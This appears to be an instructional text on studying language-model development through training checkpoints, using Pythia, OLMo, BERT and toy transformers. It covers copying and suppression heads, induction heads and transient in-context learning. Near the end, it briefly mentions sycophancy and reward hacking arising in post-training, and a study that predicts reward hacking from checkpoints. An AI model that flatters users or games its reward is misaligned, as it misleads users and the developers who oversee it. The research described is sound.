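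In the handout, the induction score rises over about 50 million tokens, and the phase transition as a whole takes about 500 million. In Pythia these would be 24 and 238 steps. Both fit easily between two checkpoints, so Pythia's checkpoints can't be used to tell them apart.

Olsson and colleagues give neither figure in their text, and their checkpoints limit what they could have measured. They saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so a rise that short would fit between two neighbouring checkpoints. They saved the large models only when the number of steps doubled, which gives checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. Those checkpoints can't support either width, so a class should treat both as unconfirmed.

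The pun exercise has a similar problem in testing whether example puns start to help as induction heads form. Its first two OLMo checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 5,000. Even with batches no larger than Pythia's, that gap would cover 8.4 billion tokens, more than three times the width of Olsson and colleagues' window.

### Two runs with denser checkpoints

Lee and colleagues found the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow induction heads in detail, so they trained a 14M model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. In this run, the scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, both rises could easily have begun between the same two checkpoints.

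In the retrained 14M model that Chen and colleagues used, the induction score climbed fairly gradually over 800 steps. If the official 14M run behaved the same way, nearly all of that climb would fall between the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a student would see it as a single jump.

The dense 160M run that teys7007 released ends at step 10,000. It has checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000, and every 200 after that. From step 1,000 to step 3,000 it has 41 checkpoints, compared with three in the official run. Checkpoints 50 steps apart would show a change lasting 500 million tokens in some detail, but they would be too far apart for one lasting 50 million.

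### A dip between the checkpoints

The 160M run comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which studies a temporary failure in indirect object identification, the task of choosing "Mary" over "John" when the prompt repeats "John". The paper counts an answer as right if the model scores "Mary" above "John", so guessing would be right half the time, and early in training the models did worse than that.

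| Run | Checkpoint with the lowest accuracy | Where the true low point could be |
|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 2,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Official 410M | 2,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Official 1B | 1,000 | 512 to 2,000 |
| Dense 160M | 2,850 | 2,800 to 2,900 |

The last column assumes that each run has a single dip and that the neighbouring checkpoints score higher. The low point can lie on either side of the lowest measurement, so its interval covers two gaps instead of one. It is unknown whether the 1B or the 160M model reached its low point first, because their intervals overlap, although the 1B model appears to be earlier in the middle column. The handout's list skips step 2,000, where the official 160M and 410M models did worst.

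At the checkpoint where its accuracy was lowest, the official 160M model was right on 31.7 percent of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so the loss alone would not reveal the dip. The dip concerns which of the two names the model gave a higher probability. On nearly 99 percent of the prompts, its most likely next token was neither name.

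**Copying comes first**

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to the model learning to copy names before it learns to suppress the wrong one. Early on, a group of attention heads raises the score of "John", the name that appears twice. Later, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. During the dip, the model has the copying heads but almost none of the suppression.

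They tested the copying part as follows:

1. They picked out heads that made the answers worse, and kept this set fixed. In the official 160M model it had 21 of the 144 heads.
2. On new prompts, they replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts without a repeated name. The model's preference shifted towards the right name in all four runs.
3. They changed only the name information that these heads read at the first "John". The heads then raised the score of the substituted name, which is what we'd expect if they copy whichever name they read.

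For the suppression part, they found the head that contributes most to the right answer in the finished model, and followed it back through training. In the official 160M model this is head 9 in layer 8:

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the score of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
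| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

They then copied the finished head's weights into the same head at step 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 percent. The preference for the right name moved 35 percent of the way to its final level in this model, 68 percent in the 410M model and 41 percent in the 1B model. This is good evidence that the lack of suppression keeps the early model from doing better. One head closes only part of the gap, so other heads must also contribute to the recovery.

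Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression might be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training text might determine the order. To find out, someone would have to change the text or intervene during training.

**What the dense run added**

The public checkpoints were enough to establish the order in which these heads developed in the official 160M model. At step 2,000, the copying heads were already doing harm and the suppressing head was nearly inactive. By step 3,000, the suppressing head was attending strongly to the repeated name.

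The dense run located the low point much more precisely and let Dahiya and Blondin compare groups of copying and suppressing heads with the same test. An effect counts as reliable here if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. The copying group was already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint compared, so the harm could have started at any time before then. The suppressing group first became reliably helpful at step 6,000, though a weaker effect may have started earlier. Dahiya and Blondin warn against reading either step as the exact point when a circuit formed.

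The evidence for the copying explanation is weaker in the dense run than in the official one. In a test against 200 control sets of similar heads, the copying heads in the official 160M model had an effect of 1.09, while the best control set had an effect of 0.06. In the dense run, the copying heads had an effect of 0.319 and the best control set 0.316.

The extra seeds are more useful for checking whether the dip is an accident of one run. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine other 160M runs, including the six that change only the data or only the initial weights. Accuracy fell below half in all nine, to between 14.7 and 36.3 percent.

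The depth of the dip varies a lot with the prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* also reports a dip of 2.9 percent for the official 160M model on 34 handwritten prompts, while *Detection Without Suppression*, a conference abstract about the same kind of dip, gives 41 percent for Pythia-160M. Students who repeat the measurement should therefore compare the shape and timing of their curve with the published one before comparing depths.

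The abstract also reports that during the dip, a probe could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a name was a repeat, but a probe on the untrained model already reached about 89 percent. If students count 80 percent as success, they will find the "mechanism" at every checkpoint and have no onset interval to report.

### Why a retrained run doesn't fill in the original

The dense 160M run started from different random weights and processed the text in a different order, so it's a second run of a similar model and not a record of what happened between the official checkpoints.

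At step 1,000, its loss on held-out text differed from that of `pythia-160m-deduped` by 0.287. That gap is about half the 0.594 drop that Dahiya and Blondin measured in the official 160M model's loss between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

From step 2,000 on, the losses never differed by more than 0.056. That largest gap occurred at step 5,000, when the loss was changing so slowly that the official model needed somewhere between 700 and 2,300 steps to improve by that much. Two runs with similar losses can therefore be far apart in development.

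The dense run probably also reached its low point later than the official run did. A low point at step 2,850 is possible in the official run, since it lies between steps 1,000 and 3,000, but accuracy would have to keep falling after step 2,000 and then climb back above its step-2,000 level in the 150 steps before step 3,000.

The individual heads don't correspond either. The copying group has 12 heads in the dense run and 21 in the official one, and only two positions appear in both, close to the 1.75 expected by chance. So a student can't look up head 9 in layer 8 of the dense run to find out what that head was doing in the official model at step 2,500.

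The learning rate may also differ between the dense run and the official run. The dense run's model card lists a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, but it doesn't give the schedule's length. If the rate reaches its minimum at step 10,000, it would be about half its peak by step 5,000, when the official run's rate was still near its maximum. Students should ask about the schedule's length before comparing anything late in the dense run.

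Lee and colleagues express the same reservation about their 14M model, which they trained on the Pile in a different order and on different hardware.

A closer copy is possible, though neither project made one. A class could start from EleutherAI's published weights at step 0, use the original batches and settings, and save checkpoints more often. It could then compare its model with the official one at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If the same heads had nearly the same scores at all three steps, the class's checkpoints in between would be a reasonable guide to the original model. The two models might not match, because small rounding differences between computers can grow during training.

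### Choosing a way around the gaps

| Approach | Approximate cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Use the dense 160M run | 13 GB for steps 1,000 to 3,000 | Order and speed of changes in that run |
| Train a new 70M model | 11 GPU-hours for 3,000 steps | The same, at any spacing, and whether a change in training shifts the timing |
| Compare ten official 160M seeds | 10 GB for three checkpoints each | Whether an order recurs, and possibly whether a change is usually fast |
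| Use OLMo or Stanford's GPT-2 models | Downloads only | Whether a pattern appears in other models |
| Interpolate between two Pythia checkpoints | Two downloads | Nothing about order or speed |

The download sizes assume two bytes per weight, as in Pythia's own files. For most classes, the dense 160M run is the best place to start because its training is already paid for.

A class that trains its own model should save the optimiser state every few hundred steps. If students find an interesting change between steps 1,200 and 1,400, they can go back to step 1,200 and repeat only those 200 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. For the 70M model, this takes less than one GPU-hour at the efficiency of the original training. Students can therefore test for a 24-step transition with little compute, as long as the repeated steps reproduce the first run.

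**Using the extra seeds**

The ten seeds have the same checkpoint schedule, so they can't narrow the onset interval of any one run. Together, they may still show how long a change usually takes. Suppose the time when the heads start to form varies evenly across runs over the 500 steps before a checkpoint. If formation takes 20 steps, each run has a 4 percent chance of being partway through at the checkpoint, and students would probably find no intermediate scores in ten runs. If it takes 400 steps, they should find about eight.

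This works only if the timing varies enough between seeds. If all ten runs formed their heads at the same step, they would be at the same stage at each checkpoint, and the extra downloads would add little.

**Other published models**

Checkpoints from another family can show whether a finding is specific to Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin tested two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs at step 1,500. In both runs, removing an early signal about repeated names improved the answers, while replacing the head that later became the suppressing head made almost no difference. In the finished models, both changes made the answers worse. The signal therefore develops before the suppressing head in a second family too, although the suppressing heads were different in the two runs.

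The OLMo result is less clear. At one early checkpoint, OLMo-1B answered 43.7 percent of prompts correctly, and replacing the information at the second mention of the repeated name increased its preference for the correct name by only 0.045. In the finished model, the same replacement reduced that preference by 5.1. The early effect could be small because OLMo develops differently, or because this checkpoint falls outside the deepest part of the dip.

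*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* describes how small transformers tend to repeat themselves during a plateau in the loss, while their internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. Both patterns also appear early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. Finding them in both families makes them less likely to be an accident of Pythia's training, but it doesn't establish when anything happens between two Pythia checkpoints.

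Before choosing another suite, students should convert its checkpoint steps to token counts and see how many checkpoints fall in the period they want to study. Even hundreds of checkpoints won't show induction heads forming if the first was saved after they had formed, as Xu found with OLMoE.

**Interpolating weights**

Students can also calculate a model "between" two checkpoints by mixing their weights:

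weights(α) = (1 − α) · weights at step 1,000 + α · weights at step 2,000

Interpolating between two checkpoints at α = 0.5 puts every weight halfway between its two saved values. Interpolation takes seconds and produces a smooth curve, but training doesn't normally move the weights in a straight line at a constant speed, so the halfway model probably never existed during training.

In a simplified example, the strength of an induction circuit is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the strength of the previous-token head and *b* is how well the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Both are 0 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 2,000.

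| What happened in training | True strength at step 1,500 | Strength of the halfway model |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* both grew steadily | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *a* grew first, and *b* jumped at step 1,600 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both jumped at step 1,200 | 1 | 0.25 |

The interpolated curve is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the endpoints, so it shouldn't appear on a plot of training history, even as a dotted line. Interpolation can still show whether the loss rises along the straight line between two checkpoints.

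### Slower changes that Pythia resolves well

After step 1,000, a change that lasts 5,000 steps has about five checkpoints in it. That is usually enough to tell a steady rise from a jump, and 5,000 steps are only 3.5 percent of the run. Several published findings are slow enough:

| Change | Measured by | Steps | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores rise quickly | van der Wal and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 |
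| More heads attend mostly to the first token in the 1B model | Xu | 3,000 to 10,000 | 8 |
| Influence between repeated pairs declines in the 14M model | Lee and colleagues | 30,000 to 143,000 | 114 |
| Function-vector heads strengthen | *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* | 16,000 to 143,000 | 128 |
| Accuracy depends on term frequency in larger models | Biderman and colleagues | 65,000 to 143,000 | 79 |

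The last column counts the checkpoints that EleutherAI saved, often many more than the researchers used. A class could therefore repeat some of these measurements in finer detail than the original papers, without training a model.

One part of a mechanism can develop quickly while another develops slowly. In the official 160M model, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name rose from 0.9 to 84.9 percent between two neighbouring checkpoints, so students can't tell how suddenly it changed. The head's direct effect on the name's score kept growing long afterwards, from −1.34 at step 3,000 to −4.59 at step 5,000 and −6.22 at the end. Students could plot this growth at more than 100 saved checkpoints.

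Checkpoints can still miss short events later in the run. A loss spike that lasts 200 steps may begin and end between two checkpoints, so the saved weights show only its after-effects. Students who find an unexplained difference between two late checkpoints should check the training log for that stretch.

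## What training checkpoints teach that final weights do not

Working around the gaps between checkpoints takes time that a class could spend on the finished model. Several researchers argue that studying only the finished model isn't enough, though not all for the same reason.

### The arguments for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who wrote her doctorate on how language models train, made her case in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay from 2023. She compares explaining a model from its final state with explaining an animal without evolution. Europeans once thought a small bird was honoured to host a cuckoo's egg, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history makes clear that the bird is a dupe. Her argument goes like this:

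1. People readily invent a purpose for any structure they can see, whether or not it has one.
2. Training can leave structures that the finished model doesn't use. Some had a function and lost it, like the human tailbone, and others were only ever side effects.
3. Tests on the finished model can't reliably pick these out. Switching off a component puts the model in a state it never met in training, and it may fail for that reason alone.
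4. Researchers should therefore repeat their analysis at several earlier checkpoints before deciding what a structure is for.

In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gave an example of a structure that a model doesn't need. Some image classifiers have neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. The classifiers got better when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Saved checkpoints could have shown when the neurons formed, but researchers had to change the training to learn that the classifiers were better without them. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions and recommends using checkpoints in addition to them.

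Developmental interpretability, a research programme associated with the organisation Timaeus, starts from mathematics. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), its premise is that two models with the same loss can differ in how complex their solutions are, and that this complexity changes when new structure forms. Measuring complexity throughout training should therefore let researchers find the stages of development and explain how each structure arose.

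The programme's main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the model's own form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the region is 2√ε wide, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, it is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. A low λ means the weights can move a long way with little increase in loss, which the programme's researchers treat as a sign of a simpler solution.

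In transformers, estimates of λ have changed at about the time known structures formed. Researchers have also calculated a version of λ for each head of a two-layer model. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, and the curves led the researchers to an undocumented circuit for common token sequences, which other tokens in the text may separate. The induction score couldn't have revealed that circuit because it measures only one pattern. But the per-head version takes a lot of compute and has been shown to work only on toy models. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

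Barez and colleagues also make an argument of their own:

1. During training, a mechanism can pass to other components, take on a new function or disappear.
2. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint may therefore fail at another.
3. Removing a component from the final model shows whether that model needs it, but not whether the ability arose *because* the component formed.
4. Researchers should therefore test explanations across checkpoints and seeds, and test claims about origins by changing the training.

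In the basic experiment, called a forked run, researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times, change one factor and compare the results. The pronoun swap in Pythia was a forked run.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should go beyond explanation and let researchers predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They object that most circuit analysis covers only one model, often at one checkpoint. They also warn that prediction alone isn't understanding, since someone could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the trend.

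Barez, Biderman and Saphra co-wrote both the review and the position paper, so the papers' agreement shouldn't count as independent support. The case has to rest on findings from studies of training.

### Grammar in BERT

Saphra also worked on one of the main examples, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. (This is a different group from the Chen, Luo and Pan who traced induction heads to training text.) They trained BERT, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and followed two measurements:

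- The attachment score measures how well the attention patterns pick out grammatical links between words.
- BLiMP, a grammar test, gives the model pairs of sentences and counts how often it rates the acceptable one higher. Guessing scores 0.5.

In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammar accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

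To date these changes, Chen and colleagues looked for the step *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where *f* is the measurement and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, the value is 0.4 at step 2,000 and 0 at step 3,000, so the formula dates the change to step 2,000, where the rise begins. Students can use it on Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints. It always picks some step, even on a curve that is only noise, so they should check that the largest value clearly stands out.

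Across seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between a finished model's syntactic attention and its abilities. Studying only finished models would therefore wrongly suggest that the attention patterns don't matter. One possible explanation for the missing correlation is that a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and every finished model has enough.

They then changed the training itself:

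new loss = normal loss + *c* · (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive *c* penalises the structure, and a negative one rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | Grammar test (BLiMP) | Language tasks after fine-tuning (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
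| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but its batch size and sequence length give 13 *billion*.)

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities seems too strong. The model that never developed the structure in the normal way still kept about 70 percent of the usual margin above chance (0.5), and they acknowledge that it found other ways to represent some of these abilities. It was also a worse language model overall, which could account for part of the drop. Penalising attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated would help to separate the effect of losing the structure from the effect of being a worse model.

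The result still shows that changing an internal structure during training changed what the model learned, which could not be shown from the final weights or a set of saved checkpoints. The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for having more of the structure did no better on grammar and much worse on everything else.

The effect also depended on when the researchers lifted the penalty. At around step 6,000, the penalised models began to improve by another strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before this, the syntactic structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it while the models were switching strategies, they got the worst models on every measure. If they waited longer, the sharp rise in the attachment score never happened. A brief penalty had a small benefit, which was no longer significant after longer training.

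Later studies have found comparable sequences. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, which they also discuss, reports that syntactic heads and induction heads take on their functions during the same period of training. Around then, the models' predictions are also most useful for estimating how long people take to read each word. Because these changes overlap, a student couldn't tell from timing alone which kind of head caused an improvement.

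### An ability that appears and fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled pictures and a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept its label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

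The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In the first, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in every sequence, so memorised labels were useless. In the second, they left the matching character out of the context, so only memorised labels could help.

Accuracy on the relabelled characters rose and later fell. Memorisation slowly improved, and the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 iterations, before in-context learning peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million iterations. Someone who had only the final weights could think that the model had never learned from context. Stopping at 500,000 iterations could make the ability seem permanent.

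Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline, but making them wider slowed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it for as long as the runs lasted.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect in a two-layer attention-only model and explains what changed. The late strategy was only partly memorisation, because the model remembered which label belonged to a character but could use this only when that label appeared somewhere in the context.

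They found the source of the change by combining weights from different checkpoints:

1. They gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch, each combined model behaved almost exactly as the original had at that point.
2. They then fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. The model's behaviour hardly changed any more.

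The switch happened in the first layer, where the heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The induction heads in the second layer remained and became part of the new strategy.

This history helps explain why the finished two-layer model relies on its first layer for the late strategy, which a one-layer transformer can learn by itself. Removing the first layer's contribution to the information that the second layer copies cut accuracy from 98.7 to 59.3 percent, where guessing gives 50. The model had built its late strategy from parts that it shared with the earlier one. A student who saw only the final weights would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the strategy needs two layers. Saphra's third premise is about cases like this, in which removing a part does great damage although the task could be done without it.

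In-context learning doesn't always fade. It persisted when Singh and colleagues used the same picture of a character in the context and in the question.

The same decline should not be expected in Pythia, where accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt kept improving until the end of training. In the 2023 experiments, each picture had come up at least 140 times on average by iteration 500,000, while the standard Pythia models make less than one full pass through their training text. Singh and colleagues trained no large language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the effect. A head in Pythia can still change its function while keeping its place in the network. Barez and colleagues cite induction heads that turned into function-vector heads.

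### Objections to the developmental view

Many questions about a model can be answered from its final weights alone. Saphra agrees that a static model is enough to show which neurons respond to a property, or what information is still accessible. Users also deal only with the finished model, which is one reason to doubt, as Nanda does, that understanding a system requires studying its training.

Once students learn what a component does, they usually start explaining why it is there, and the final weights can mislead them. For example, head 7 in layer 5 of Pythia 1B looks like a borderline induction head in the final weights, so a student might guess that it never developed properly. The checkpoints show that it was once one of the two strongest induction heads. A student who only wants to know whether the final model uses the head doesn't need this history.

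A more serious worry is that checkpoints give students new material for invented explanations. Suppose ten heads and ten abilities each appear between steps 512 and 4,000, where Pythia has four gaps between checkpoints. If they are spread evenly and independently across those gaps, about 25 of the 100 head-ability pairs will appear in the same gap by chance. A student could write a convincing story about any of these pairs. The Bau Lab's rule that such a match in timing makes a circuit "likely necessary" encourages this.

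Barez and colleagues concede that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new abilities is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism, decide what to measure and then go back through the checkpoints. Memorisation is an exception, as researchers have tried to forecast, before training ends, which texts a model will memorise. Biderman and colleagues report that intermediate checkpoints gave better forecasts than smaller, fully trained models. A class can also guard against hindsight by making predictions. Students can pick an attention head and an ability from one Pythia seed, then write down what should happen in the other nine before loading them.

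Checkpoints can also rule out an explanation. Saphra's group found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters, and suspected that some had become trapped with a poor strategy. But the models in the poor cluster might just have been learning more slowly and would catch up later. Across several checkpoints, the models at the centre of each cluster became more tied to it, which supported the idea that some models were trapped, although some others did move to the better cluster.

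Saphra writes that repeating an analysis at several checkpoints has "very little overhead". That is true of attention scores on a small model, which a student can compute at 12 checkpoints in one session, but less true of probes, because students may have to train new ones at each checkpoint.

Time spent on checkpoints can also leave less time for causal tests. With a budget of 48 ablations, a student can test every head in the 70M model at one checkpoint, or four heads at 12 checkpoints. A class that has not yet learned ablation should start with the finished model. After that, a sensible compromise is to score attention for every head at every checkpoint, then ablate only the heads that stand out, at the few checkpoints where something changes. The Bau Lab gives similar advice.

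Finally, Pythia dates from 2023 and was trained only to predict text, so it may be a poor guide to current models. Companies now add a long post-training stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve tasks. Barez and colleagues say that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high training score without doing what the developers intended) arise mainly in post-training, which Pythia's checkpoints don't cover.

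The same methods can be useful for studying post-training, since it is also training. Barez and colleagues describe a study that compared successive checkpoints during training on human feedback and predicted later reward hacking with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pretraining still matters. In another study they discuss, researchers trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered in different ways. Filtering out text related to biological weapons kept the models from learning the targeted knowledge, which was then hard to restore through later fine-tuning.

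These are good reasons to study training, but they don't show that current models develop as Pythia did. Checking that would require checkpoints from those models, and Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely provide them, even when they give some access to a model's internals. Large models with more than one training run to compare are even rarer.

### Which questions need checkpoints

Students should make the question precise before choosing a method. "What data produced this head?" can mean which texts mattered in this run, or which would usually matter if someone shuffled the data and trained again. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. "Is it needed?" is also ambiguous, because a finished model can depend on a head that a new model could learn to do without. In the table, "needed" means needed by the finished model.

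| Student's question | Are final weights enough? | Are Pythia's checkpoints enough? | Is new training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this head do? | Yes, with attention patterns and a check of its output | Yes, and they also show any earlier role | No |
| Is it needed now? | Usually, with ablation and control heads | Yes, but the test itself uses only the final one | No |
| When did it form? | No | Yes, to within an onset interval | Only to study the timing more finely, in a new run |
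| Would it form again? | Not from one run; several seeds show whether it is there at the end | Yes for the sizes with ten seeds, under Pythia's settings | Yes, for other sizes or settings |
| What data produced it? | No | No, though the published batches can suggest candidates | Yes, with those texts removed or changed |
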